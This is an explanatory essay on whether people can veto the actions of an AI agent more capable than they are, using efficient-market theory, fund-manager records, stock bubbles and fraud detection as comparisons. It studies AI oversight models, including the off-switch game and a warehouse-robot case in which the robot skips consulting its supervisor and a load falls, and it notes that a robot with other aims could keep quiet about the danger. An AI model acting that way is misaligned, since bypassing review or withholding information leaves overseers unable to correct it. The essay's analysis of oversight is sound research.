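# Vetoing a Stronger Agent's Actions Versus Outpredicting It

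## What is the difference between outpredicting an agent and vetoing it?

Human oversight of an AI system usually means that a person, or a weaker AI system that people trust more, reviews the system's proposed actions and can stop them. Few people object to this while the reviewer understands the work at least as well as the system does. The doubts begin once the system predicts and plans better than its reviewer. Financial markets are a discouraging comparison, because skilled investors spend their careers studying share prices and rarely find a mistake they can profit from. If they rarely succeed, it seems unlikely that people will find the mistakes of a machine that reasons better than they do.

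The comparison conflates outpredicting an agent with vetoing its actions. The agent is the system that proposes or takes actions, and the overseer is the person or weaker AI system that reviews them. An overseer outpredicts the agent if its forecasts, or bets based on them, are better on average than the agent's. An overseer vetoes an action by stopping it, so that a default action happens instead. The default might be to do nothing, ask a person, or do the job in a simpler way.

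### Efficient prices and efficient agents

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can use that information to earn returns above those that the risk warrants. As the economist John Cochrane explains in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, traders who see a sign of good news that is not yet reflected in the price will buy, pushing the price up until they can no longer profit from the sign. A market that is efficient in this sense need not be fair or well run, and it can crash, as long as nobody could have predicted the crash. Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for work on the hypothesis, never held it in its pure form. Gathering information and trading on it cost money, so the extreme version is "surely false", as he wrote in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991). He thought a weaker version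 more sensible, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on any more of it would cost more than it earned. Even this version is hard to test, because a researcher who finds predictable returns must first specify what return a given risk deserves, and can then never be certain whether the market is inefficient or that specification is wrong.

In The Joe Walker Podcast's *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Joe Walker raised the question of how efficient markets are. Fama preferred to ask whom they are efficient for, and answered almost everybody. The exceptions are company insiders, who know things that will move the price, and a very small fraction of professional investors.

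Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, extended this relative notion from prices to minds. His article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, on the explanatory website Arbital, defines two properties that an agent can have relative to you within some domain. An agent is epistemically efficient if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence asked for the number of hydrogen atoms in a star will get the number wrong, but you should not expect it to guess 10% too high, because it could follow any reasoning that led you to expect this and correct for it. Yudkowsky compares this to share prices. The prices of large American companies sometimes jump by 10% in a month, which makes the earlier price look mistaken, but anyone who claims a reliable method for predicting those jumps is almost certainly wrong.

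The other property, instrumental efficiency, concerns plans, and an agent has it relative to you if you cannot think of a strategy that serves its goals better than the one it chose. Yudkowsky's usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If you think plan Y would yield more paperclips than plan X, you should doubt that the machine will pick X, and if it does, you should suspect that you misjudged one of the plans. Similarly, when a strong chess program makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, the player has probably misjudged the move or the position, and the move is little evidence of a weakness in the program.

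An agent that is only somewhat better than you is not efficient relative to you. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that a moderately stronger chess opponent will usually beat you but will still make blunders that you correctly recognise. An opponent is efficient when the gap is so wide that a bad-looking move makes you distrust your own analysis. An agent may meet this standard in one domain but not in another.

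### The argument from markets

Together, these ideas suggest an argument against human oversight of superhuman systems. The version below is a reconstruction from parts that usually appear separately.

1. Skilled people cannot find predictable errors in the prices of heavily traded assets.
2. A superhuman agent stands to people as such a market stands to investors.
3. So people cannot find a superhuman agent's errors.
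4. Overseeing an agent requires finding its errors.
5. So people cannot oversee a superhuman agent.

The closest published argument is the page by Yudkowsky and Soares. They start with an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes Super Mario, which gives him no advantage because the sellers know about Super Mario too. They then generalise to relative efficiency and warn anyone who expects to find a winning move against a superintelligence that wants them gone that "the only winning move is not to play." They are writing about an open contest with a hostile machine, and they advise against building it. A reviewer who can refuse the machine's proposals one at a time is in a different position, at least while the machine needs approval to act, so steps 4 and 5 go beyond what they wrote.

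Step 1 is largely established, and fund managers' results support it well enough for this argument. Step 2 depends on the analogy. One commenter on the Arbital article offered a short proof in favour of this step. Suppose that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows of, and that it is better than people at every task, including predicting its own remaining errors. Then it could foresee any error that people could, and would already have removed it. The proof is valid, but its second assumption already contains most of what it was meant to show.

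Yudkowsky himself limits the analogy to epistemic efficiency. Market prices are no precedent for instrumental efficiency, because prices do not choose among strategies. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-traded market and get a nuclear plant design that no engineer could improve. Companies do choose strategies, but they are visibly inefficient at it. A firm's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive or drops a policy that many traders had known for years to be a mistake. The mistake lasted because the traders had no way to make money by correcting it. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence that people will not beat a superhuman agent's forecasts than that they cannot find fault with its plans, which are what an overseer has to review.

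Chess is the better precedent for plans, though an imperfect one. The leading program, Stockfish, has a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, according to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess*. *Man and machine* (2025), a chess column in The Spectator Australia, reports that a rival engine, Leela, in a version tuned to start a knight down, beat the world number two, Hikaru Nakamura, by 14 to 2 at fast play. The same column prints a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated its position as close to a certain win while Leela gave up its queen to reach a fortress, a set-up that the stronger side cannot enter. The game was drawn after 132 moves. According to the column, human players can readily see what Stockfish missed. It took another engine to find the sacrifice, and no human spectator would have held the position for long without help, but people who would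 lose almost every game to Stockfish could still tell that it was wrong on this point.

In the discussion below the Arbital article, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the emphasis on epistemic efficiency, which he described roughly as being "smarter in every way" than somebody. He had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depended on it. The systems people worry about are smarter in some ways, and he thought the safety problem doesn't change qualitatively when a system becomes smarter in every way. He considered efficiency sufficient for many of the interesting consequences but necessary for almost none. He added that assuming an agent is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, if anything. Many of his disagreements with others, he said, came from his willingness to start with a similar assumption, that the agent is efficient relative to an average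 college graduate.

Yudkowsky answered that it is very plausible to expect efficiency from enough raw cognitive power. Assuming efficiency is also a quick way to answer anyone who predicts that an advanced AI will do something a human could easily improve on. But he conceded that people often assume more efficiency than their conclusions need. This matters for the argument above because, if an agent can be dangerous before it is efficient, showing that overseers cannot beat an efficient agent settles less than it seems to. An agent well short of efficiency can still do great harm, and an efficient agent may still propose actions that an overseer can see are harmful.

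### What a veto requires

Someone who defends the veto can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, because the argument uses "error" in two senses. In steps 1 to 3, an error is a failure by the agent's own standards, whether a forecast that misses in a foreseeable direction or a plan that gets the agent less of what it wants. But an overseer needs to catch actions that are bad for people, and these need not be mistakes by the agent.

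Suppose the agent estimates a quantity as m when its true value is x. The agent takes action a, and the default action is d. Let A(a) be how well action a scores on the agent's own goals, H(a) be how good it is for people, and E be the expected value given everything the overseer knows.

| Task | What the overseer must have |
|---|---|
| Outpredict the agent | a predictable error in its estimate: E[m − x] is not zero |
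| Improve on its plan | some action b with E[A(b)] > E[A(a)] |
| Veto its action | a judgement that E[H(a)] < E[H(d)] |

Epistemic efficiency rules out the first row and instrumental efficiency rules out the second, but neither refers to H. Suppose an agent that runs a city's waterworks solely to cut this quarter's running costs proposes to stop disinfecting the water. The board may be unable to name a cheaper plan or find any bias in the agent's cost forecasts. It can still refuse, because its members all know that untreated water can make people sick.

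The notation also shows when a veto would be useless. If A and H were the same, so that the agent wanted exactly what is good for people, a correct veto would mean the overseer had found an option, d, that scored higher on the agent's own goals. An instrumentally efficient agent leaves no such option for the overseer to find, so vetoing its actions could only do harm or have no effect. A veto can be useful because A and H may differ, or because the overseer may know something the agent does not, in which case the agent is not efficient.

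*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of the third row. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to decide. The plan is worth some amount U to the human, which the robot does not know for certain, and switching off is worth zero. A rational human lets the plan go ahead exactly when U is zero or more, so only the sign of U matters to her. She does not need to know whether a bad plan is worth −10 or −10 million, or to have a better plan of her own. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which generalises the model, calls this restricted power "permit-or-shutdown" oversight, because the result is either the action the AI proposed or a halt. Overseers who may also substitute their own action have more power, but to use it well they need some of the planning skill they are assumed to lack.

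The robot in this model has a reason to let the human switch it off. It wants what she wants but is unsure what that is, and her decision gives it information about her preferences. It loses this reason if it is certain of her preferences and thinks she may choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off.

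Others give the same reply for different reasons. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett thinks people could feasibly tell whether an AI slightly smarter than they are is taking bad actions, because evaluating is usually easier than generating. That reason needs separate examination, and the claim depends heavily on the word "slightly". In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson notes that economic models of people who hire better-informed agents typically assume the agents are perfectly rational, yet the losses in those models are limited. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, where it is far from obvious that the child does worse by picking cleverer ones. The monarch could not outpredict any of them, so the example counts against step 4. It is weaker support for the veto in particular, because human advisers also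 answer to laws, rivals and their own reputations, and because Hanson allows that something special about the relation between people and AI could break the pattern.

### When the overseer misjudges the consequences

H(a) depends on what will happen if the agent takes action a and on how much people mind. An overseer is the authority on how much people mind, but the agent knows more about what will happen, so its skill at prediction matters again.

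*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) splits an action's value into the likelihood of each outcome, which the AI knows, and the worth of that outcome to the human, which only she knows. Multiplying the two for each outcome and adding the results gives the action's value. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab at an item on a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that the shelf bracket is giving way and that the load will probably topple into the aisle. The floor supervisor cannot see this. By her values, the grab is worth −840 if the bracket is failing and +430 if it is sound, and she puts the chance of a failing bracket at 30%. The grab's expected value to her is therefore 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or +49, so she would let the robot go ahead. In this model, the robot decides whether to consult her and incurs a penalty if it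 does. It foresees that she would approve, so it goes ahead without asking, and the load falls.

The supervisor's values and arithmetic are correct, and she would have stopped the grab had she put the chance of a bad bracket above about 34%. The off-switch model makes a more favorable assumption about human error. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow the human to make mistakes, those mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. With the noise in her choices set to one unit, the human lets through a plan worth −1 about 27% of the time and a plan worth −5 less than 1% of the time. That may be fair for a reviewer who understands a proposal but is careless, whereas Tong's supervisor is attentive but uninformed. She does weigh the size of the harm, and at a 30% chance of a bad bracket she would refuse the grab if the loss came to more than about 1,003. But she still lets through a loss of 840,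 nearly twice what a sound bracket would gain her, because she cannot tell that it will happen.

So step 4 is false as it stands, but it can be replaced with the weaker premise that overseeing an agent requires telling which of its actions would turn out worse for people than the default. How far the market evidence threatens that premise depends on how much prediction this requires. The waterworks case requires almost none, but in the shelf bracket case the supervisor needs a fact that only the robot has, and her best hope is to get it from the robot. Tong shows that the supervisor can do this if she and the robot both treat a request for review as a sign of danger. She then halts the grab, and the failure disappears. But Tong's robot and supervisor share a single payoff. A robot with other aims could keep quiet about the bracket, and the supervisor would be left with her +49.

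## What does the record of fund managers show?

The argument from markets starts with the claim that skilled people cannot find predictable errors in the prices of heavily traded assets. Most of the evidence comes from active funds, whose managers choose the shares they expect to do well. Index funds, also called passive funds, hold every share in an index, such as the S&P 500 for large American companies, in proportion to its value. If active managers could find such errors, their funds should do better than the index.

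Most active fund managers do worse than the index they are measured against. S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500, has regularly published this comparison since 2002 under the name SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active). *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that 79% of active funds investing in large American companies returned less than the S&P 500 in 2025, and that a majority beat it in only three of the 25 years on record. In the first half of 2026, shares of smaller companies did better than those of the largest, which helped managers whose holdings differed from the index. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) found that 67% of large-company funds still trailed it.

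### How the counts work

S&P lists the funds that existed at the start of a period and counts each one equally, whatever its size. A fund that closes or merges during the period counts as a failure. Counting only the surviving funds would make the industry look better than it was, because bad funds close more often.

Investors can't track an index without paying something, so the comparison is slightly unfair to managers. The research firm Morningstar compares active funds with real index funds, after the fees of both. *US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) found that 38% of active funds of all kinds survived and beat the index funds in 2025, and 21% did so over the ten years to 2025. The one-year figure rose to just over 40% in the year to June 2026 (Morningstar, 2026). Results were better outside large American shares. The ten-year figure for corporate bond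 funds, for example, was 52%.

Fees explain only part of the shortfall. The *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* by Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty reports the returns, before fees, of accounts that managers run for large institutions. The table shows its results for large American companies beside the fund figures from S&P and Morningstar. Morningstar's "large blend" funds favour neither fast-growing companies nor cheap ones.

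| Type of fund or account | Compared with | Failed to win in 2025 | Failed to win over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-company funds, after fees | S&P 500 | 79% | 86% |
| Institutional accounts, before fees | S&P 500 | 67% | 82% |
| Large-blend funds, after fees | real index funds | 68% | 92% |

Managers report the institutional figures themselves, so the figures probably don't understate their performance. When Ganti and colleagues add fees, but not trading costs, back to the returns of ordinary large-company funds, 78% still trail their benchmark over ten years.

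Weighting funds by their assets, instead of counting each fund equally, can sharply change the results. In 2025, 82.5% of "large-cap core" funds, S&P's rough equivalent of large blend, trailed the index, and the average fund in the group returned 14.3%. Weighted by assets, however, the group's average return was 19.7%, above the index's 17.9%, because the biggest funds did well. In 2026, three finance professors, Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley, recalculated the SPIVA record with funds weighted by assets. They also used real index funds for comparison and counted closed funds' returns up to closure. By their method, 55% of active American stock funds, weighted by assets, trailed over 20 years, compared with 92% of funds in SPIVA's count, according to Financial Planning's *Investment scorecard 'systematically' understates active performance, study says*. An advocacy group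 for fund companies commissioned the work.

Weighting funds by dollars is the better way to measure how investors fared, but counting funds is the better way to measure how often skilled people find mistakes in prices, since each fund is roughly one team's attempt. Weighting by dollars also favours funds with low fees. Robin Powell, who writes for a firm that advises clients to buy index funds, cites an analysis by Morningstar's Jeffrey Ptak in which the largest 1% of funds held about 34% of the assets and charged around half as much as the smallest quarter. Whether measured by dollars or by number of funds, more than half fell short over 20 years.

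### Whether winners keep winning

If some managers are skilled, the same ones should keep winning. In the *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues followed the 164 large-company funds that ranked in the best quarter of their group in 2021. None stayed in the best quarter for all four of the following years.

This is weaker evidence against skill than it sounds, because a manager with modest skill would usually fail the test too. If rankings were random each year, a fund would have a 1 in 4 chance of staying in the top quarter each year and a 1 in 256 chance of doing so four years running. Among 164 funds, the expected number that would do this is about 0.6, so zero is the most likely result. Staying in the top half is easier, and 15 of 334 funds (4.5%) did it, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance.

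Results vary widely over shorter periods. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about twice what chance predicts. A year earlier, Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski had reported 9% on the same test in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024*. Managers' skill can hardly have changed that much in a year. More likely, many funds share a style, such as a preference for fast-growing companies, and rise and fall together as that style goes in and out of favour. Of the large-company funds ranked in the bottom quarter over the three years to 2022, 49% ranked in the top quarter over the next three, while only 6% of those that started in the top quarter stayed there.

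Morningstar's success rate for corporate bond funds also fell sharply, from 67% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. Morningstar blames the American tariffs announced in April 2025, which led managers to change their portfolios in ways that lost money once markets recovered. A single year's score depends heavily on that year's market, so the ten- and twenty-year figures are better evidence.

### Why the average manager has to lose

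Even the long record is weaker evidence about individual judgement than it seems, partly because some of it follows from addition. The economist William Sharpe showed this in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991).

Suppose all the shares in a market are worth $100 billion. Index funds hold $40 billion of them, and 60 active funds hold $1 billion each. Over a year the market gains 10%, or $10 billion. The index funds own the same mix of shares as the market, so they also gain 10%, or $4 billion. The remaining $6 billion goes to the active funds, so their average gain before costs is also 10%, however talented their managers are. If active funds cost 1% a year and index funds cost 0.1%, investors earn an average of 9% in active funds and 9.9% in index funds.

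Skill affects only how the active funds divide the $6 billion. If 20 of them have better managers and earn 13% each, or $2.6 billion together, the other 40 get the remaining $3.4 billion, which is 8.5% each. Two-thirds of the funds then trail the market before fees, although the average active dollar matches it. If every manager became twice as good at reading company accounts, prices might become more accurate, but the active funds as a group would still earn the market return.

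Active investors compete with one another, so their average result measures their costs and carries almost no information about how well they spot mistakes. People who review an AI system's actions do not compete in this way. If all of them improve, all of them can stop more harm.

Sharpe's arithmetic assumes that index funds never need to trade, but companies issue and buy back shares and the indexes themselves change. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, disputes the equality on this ground, since active investors can profit from taking the other side of those trades. Mutual funds are also only some of the active investors in the market, and Sharpe allows that professionals could win as a group if private investors lost enough to them. Since the arithmetic alone does not make fund managers lose, the fact that most of them trail even before fees suggests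 that they have little advantage over the other people who trade.

### Where a skilled manager's advantage goes

Outperformance may also fail to persist even when managers are skilled. In Berk and Green's model in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), investors send money to managers with good records, and a manager's advantage shrinks as the fund grows.

If a manager can find mispriced shares worth an extra $5 million a year, that is a 5% advantage on a fund of $100 million. Investors notice and send more money, but the manager has no more good ideas than before, and larger trades push prices against the fund. When the fund reaches $500 million, the same $5 million is only 1%. If the fee is also 1%, investors earn no more than the market return and stop adding money. The manager still finds $5 million of mispricing a year but collects all of it in fees, so the fund's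 record after fees looks like that of a manager with no skill.

Berk and Green fitted a 2002 version of the model to data on fund flows and closures, and found the data consistent with 80% of managers having at least enough skill to earn back their fees. The 80% figure depends on the model, and Farnsworth (2025) argues in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* that the model mishandles what happens when investment returns push a fund away from its best size. The institutional accounts are also a problem, because the manager in the example beats the market by 1% before fees, whereas 82% of large-company accounts trailed it before fees over the past decade. Berk and Green show that a flat record can hide skill, but other evidence is needed to show that managers have it.

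Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz gave a more general reason in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Their argument supports Fama's view that prices cannot reflect all information while research costs money. If prices did, people would stop doing research, prices would become less accurate, and research would become profitable again. If a year of research on a company costs $100,000, more traders will do it until the expected profit falls to $100,000.

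At that point, people who do research know more than people who don't, but both groups earn the same on average after costs. Judging by returns alone, anyone would conclude that the researchers had learned nothing. This also affects the comparison between a market and a superhuman agent, because an accurate share price is partly a product of human checking. Share prices are hard to beat largely because many people find errors in them and trade on what they find.

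### Separating luck from skill

These arguments show that poor average returns are compatible with widespread skill, but not that the skill exists. Fama and Kenneth French tested for it directly in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), using the monthly returns of American share funds from 1984 to 2006.

With thousands of funds, some will have excellent records by luck alone, so Fama and French tested whether there were more excellent records than luck would produce. For each fund, they estimated the return left over after accounting for the market and common styles of investing. They subtracted this estimate from the fund's returns to create an artificial history in which every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Then they drew months at random from this history 10,000 times and measured how widely the funds' results spread.

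Real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every rank. Managers appeared to have enough skill to earn back their costs only at the very top. This counts against Berk and Green, whose model predicts results close to the simulated ones, with investors breaking even against the market. When Fama and French added the funds' published expenses back, they found managers at the extremes who were better or worse than luck could explain. Some people can evidently find errors in share prices, but few find enough of them to leave their investors better off.

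Even that small group may be too large. Crane and Crotty (2018), in *Passive versus Active Fund Performance*, applied methods for measuring managers' skill to index funds, which do not try to pick winning shares. The methods identified about the same proportion of index funds as skilled as they did active funds. The best active managers also looked less impressive when compared with the spread of index funds' results. Researchers disagree, and Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2019), in *Challenging the Conventional Wisdom on Active Management*, review two decades of research on whether the standard view is too harsh. But no count or test described here suggests that most managers of large-company funds can beat the market after costs.

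The first step of the argument therefore holds only in a narrow form, which is that few people find errors in heavily traded prices that are large and regular enough to raise their average returns after costs. An overseer with a veto instead needs to recognise the occasional very bad case, and a fund's return is a poor measure of that ability. Suppose a company that makes up 0.5% of an index turns out to be a fraud and its shares become worthless, while all the other shares gain 10%. The index gains 9.45%. A manager who recognised the fraud, left out that company and otherwise copied the index gains 10%, or 9% after a 1% fee. The manager's only decision that year was right, but the fund still counts as having failed to beat the market.

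## Can people foresee disasters in a market they cannot beat?

Investors who cannot beat the market might still be able to tell when part of it is heading for disaster. Fama doubts this. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an irrational price rise that implies a predictable strong decline, and in 2016 he said nobody had found a statistical way to identify one. If he is right, investors cannot recognise even their largest losses in advance, so the market evidence counts against vetoing a stronger agent's actions as well as against outpredicting it.

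Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested Fama's claim on American share prices from 1928 to 2012. They looked for industries whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To leave out recoveries from a slump, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They found 40 of these run-ups. They counted a crash if an industry's shares fell by at least 40% from any point in the next two years.

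Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after a run-up, the 40 industries returned about 0% on average, the same as the market. But 21 of the 40 (53%) crashed, compared with a 14% chance of a crash for an industry in an ordinary two-year period.

Both findings can hold because the industries that didn't crash did very well. The 21 that crashed lost 42% on average over two years, and the other 19 gained 46%. Someone who put the same amount into all 40 would have roughly broken even, with a return of (21 × −42% + 19 × 46%) / 40, or about −0.2%. An efficient market limits average returns, but some industries can still be more likely to collapse than others.

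The chance of a crash also rose with the size of the run-up. In the table, a boom means a return over the following two years that exceeds the return on safe government bills by at least 40%.

| Minimum two-year gain, in total and above the market | Run-ups | Crashed | Boomed | Average return above the market over the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 1% |
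| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | −10% |

The negative averages in the last two rows come from so few episodes that they could easily be chance. The crash rates are harder to dismiss, and they look similar abroad. Of 107 run-ups in 31 other countries, 53 (about 50%) ended in a crash, compared with an ordinary rate of 24%. The foreign data are only partly independent, since many countries shared the same booms, such as the commodities boom before 2008.

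Greenwood and colleagues also looked for signs that separate the run-ups that crash from those that don't. Prices in the industries that crashed had become more volatile and had risen fastest near the end, with the newest companies gaining most. In those industries, 34% of companies had issued new shares, compared with 22% in the industries that didn't crash. Heavy trading, which people often associate with bubbles, was just as common in the run-ups that lasted. Some of these signs also predicted average returns, which would give investors a way to outpredict the market. The evidence for these signs is the weakest part of the paper, because the researchers tried 11 characteristics on 40 episodes. Under their strictest correction for multiple tests, only the late acceleration in prices still helped to identify American crashes.

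### Why a correct warning may not pay

An investor who expects a crash can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, ideally at a lower price, but the timing is difficult. Even in the 21 run-ups that ended in a crash, prices rose for about another six months, and by another 30% on average, before peaking.

Computer hardware stocks passed the 100% threshold in March 1999. They gained another 113% over the next 17 months before collapsing, and two years after the warning they were 32% below their March 1999 price. An investor who sold $100 of these shares short in March 1999 would have made $32 by holding the position for the full two years, but would have been down $113 at the peak. If the investor had run out of money or nerve before the collapse, they would have lost heavily despite forecasting it correctly.

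Professional investors seem to have understood this. The Evidence-Based Investor describes research by Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, which found that hedge funds bought technology shares during the dot-com boom instead of betting against them. Greenwood and colleagues found it virtually impossible to beat the market over one year by leaving an industry after a run-up, but possible over two years or more for investors who also used signs such as volatility and share issuance.

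To profit from a crash, an investor has to know roughly when it will happen and have enough money to wait for it. A person who refuses to own the shares needs neither. Nobody can force that person to buy, although it may take some resolve to keep refusing while other people's shares double.

### Avoiding every industry after a run-up

An overseer could apply these findings by vetoing any proposal to hold an industry's shares once the industry has passed the 100% threshold. Over the 84 years, this rule would have avoided 21 crashes and raised 19 false alarms.

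Some of the false alarms were expensive. The rule would have sold software companies in August 1978, just before they gained 128% in two years. On average, though, following the rule would have cost nothing, and the result depended on the default action, which here means where the investor put the money after selling. An investor who moved it into the rest of the market would have earned about the same as one who didn't sell. Moving it into government bills would have earned about 10 percentage points more over two years, though a difference that size could be chance. Bills did better because the whole market tended to do badly after these run-ups.

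The rule's benefit was avoiding large losses. At their worst point in the two years, the industries that crashed had fallen 60% on average, and the others 20%. A pension fund that could not survive a 40% loss might value this protection highly, even though it wouldn't raise the fund's average return.

But the rule would have missed most crashes, because most industries that crashed had not doubled first. The American data cover about 49,500 industry-months (one industry in one month), and in 14% of them, or roughly 7,000, the industry fell 40% within the next two years. The 21 crashes that followed run-ups can account for only a small part of those 7,000.

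Stating such a rule today is also easier than acting on it was then. Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood studied expert opinion about individual American shares that soared and then crashed. According to the summary in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025), analysts forecast exceptional growth as prices surged, few investors sold short, and the press rarely used the word "bubble". The crash risk was highest where the forecasts were most bullish. The warning signs were public, but most experts did not act on them.

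### Is it only volatility?

Matthew Richardson, a finance professor at New York University, questions whether the run-ups reveal anything about bubbles. An industry with more volatile prices is more likely both to double and to fall by 40%. Richardson's *Discussion of "Bubbles for Fama"* starts from a standard model in which prices move at random with no upward trend. The expected largest fall from a peak is then σ√(πT/2), where σ is the yearly volatility and T is the number of years. For a typical industry σ is 26%, or 20% after removing the market's own movements. Over two years the formula gives 46% or 35%, which Richardson rounds to about 40%. With the upward trend that shares normally have, he puts the figure at about 33%. Ordinary volatility and some bad luck may therefore be enough, without a bubble, to cause a fall that counts as a crash in *Bubbles for Fama*.

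Richardson then checked what happened after large falls. If run-ups predict crashes only because they pick out volatile industries, large falls should predict crashes too. Industries that had fallen sharply were indeed more likely to crash afterwards, and neither run-ups nor falls predicted average returns.

Greenwood and colleagues have a partial answer. When they compared industries with similar past volatility, those with a recent run-up still crashed much more often. They also argue that volatility should make further booms more likely, but in their data booms became somewhat rarer as run-ups got larger.

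Later work supports Richardson on booms. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the industry test on data from 1871 to 1938 and extended the original data to 2024. In both samples, prices were flat on average after a run-up, as in the original study. Among industries whose prices had doubled within a year, a crash and another boom were both much more likely than usual over the next year. They conclude that a boom is a sign that an industry is volatile, at least for a while.

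Their figures for the market as a whole are less alarming. They found 394 three-year periods in which it gained at least 50%. Within the next five years, the market gained another 50% or more after 144 of these periods and lost the whole earlier gain after only 50. But losing the whole gain is a stricter test than a 40% fall, and the periods overlap, so a single event such as the October 1929 crash appears in many of them.

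Overlap is a problem for the industry data too. Software, hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment count as four run-ups, although all were part of the dot-com boom. Richardson estimates that the 40 run-ups contain only about 20 independent ones, half of which crashed. The main result still holds, because if 20 independent run-ups each had the ordinary 14% chance of a crash, ten or more would crash only about once in 7,000 tries. The small sample is a much bigger problem for the search for warning signs, which in effect compares ten crashes with ten other episodes on 11 characteristics.

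An investor trying to beat the market needs to know whether a run-up predicts a fall or only wide swings in both directions, because wide swings offer no profit on average. The distinction matters less to an investor trying to avoid a ruinous loss. A 53% chance of losing 40% is just as dangerous if the run-up predicts only wide swings, though in that case staying out of the market also means giving up a better than usual chance of a boom.

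### Warnings in option prices

An investor can also learn about the danger from option prices. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it pays out if the share falls below that price. Suppose a share costs $100, an option to sell it at $80 next month costs $1.00, and an option to sell it at $79 costs $0.95. An investor who buys the first option and sells the second pays 5 cents. The pair pays $1 if the share ends the month at $79 or below, and nothing if it ends at $80 or above. A price of 5 cents for that dollar suggests that traders put the chance of such a fall at about 5%.

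The true chance is usually lower, because people pay extra for insurance against bad times. Martin and Shi (2025) report in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile* that probabilities calculated in this way forecast crashes quite well, but overstate the danger most when investors are frightened. They derive a formula that corrects for this. It gives a minimum probability of a crash for each share, and they argue that the true probability should be close to that minimum. They report that the formula forecast crashes successfully, including in data they had not used to develop it, and that it did better than several more flexible statistical models, which fitted the particular crises in past data too closely.

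Option prices may be least reliable for the riskiest shares. *Does the Options Market Underreact to Firms' Left-Tail Risk?* finds that crash protection is too cheap for the companies most likely to suffer extreme losses, because traders underestimate how volatile those companies' shares will be. An investor who relied on these option prices would underestimate the risk.

Still, a person who uses option prices to decide which shares to avoid is relying on the market's forecast and adding only a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. An overseer could use an agent's forecasts in the same way, but only if the agent reports them honestly. Tong's warehouse supervisor, for example, could have used the robot's sensor readings like this.

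### When somebody is hiding the harm

*Bubbles for Fama* uses share prices that anyone could look up. Corporate fraud is harder to spot because the people who know most about it are trying to conceal it.

Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that had misrepresented their accounts. Short selling of their shares rose steadily above its normel level during the 19 months before the public found out, especially where the misconduct was severe. Misconduct tended to be discovered faster when there was more short selling, which also kept the shares from becoming as overpriced as they otherwise would have. This is good evidence that people can recognise hidden harm from outside a company. But the exposure came well over a year after the suspicion began, and a study of exposed companies can't show how many frauds the short sellers missed.

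Companies often fight short sellers. Lamont, in *Go Down Fighting*, examined 266 companies that had threatened short sellers, taken action against them, or accused them of lying or breaking the law. Over the following year, the companies' shares trailed the market by about 2% a month, so the short sellers had generally been right that the shares were overpriced. Lamont argues that obstacles to short selling let the high prices last.

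Hedge funds sometimes publish their case against a company. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (2026) links these campaigns to share price falls of about 7% beyond what market movements would explain, and finds no evidence that the funds' public statements are manipulative. But publishing a case can be risky. People who had bet against the video game retailer GameStop received threats of violence in early 2021, and faced calls to testify about what they had done.

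Short sellers are only one group that might catch a fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed the alleged fraud. Auditors exposed only 10% of the cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, exposed only 7%. Employees exposed 17%, while journalists and the regulators of particular industries exposed 13% each.

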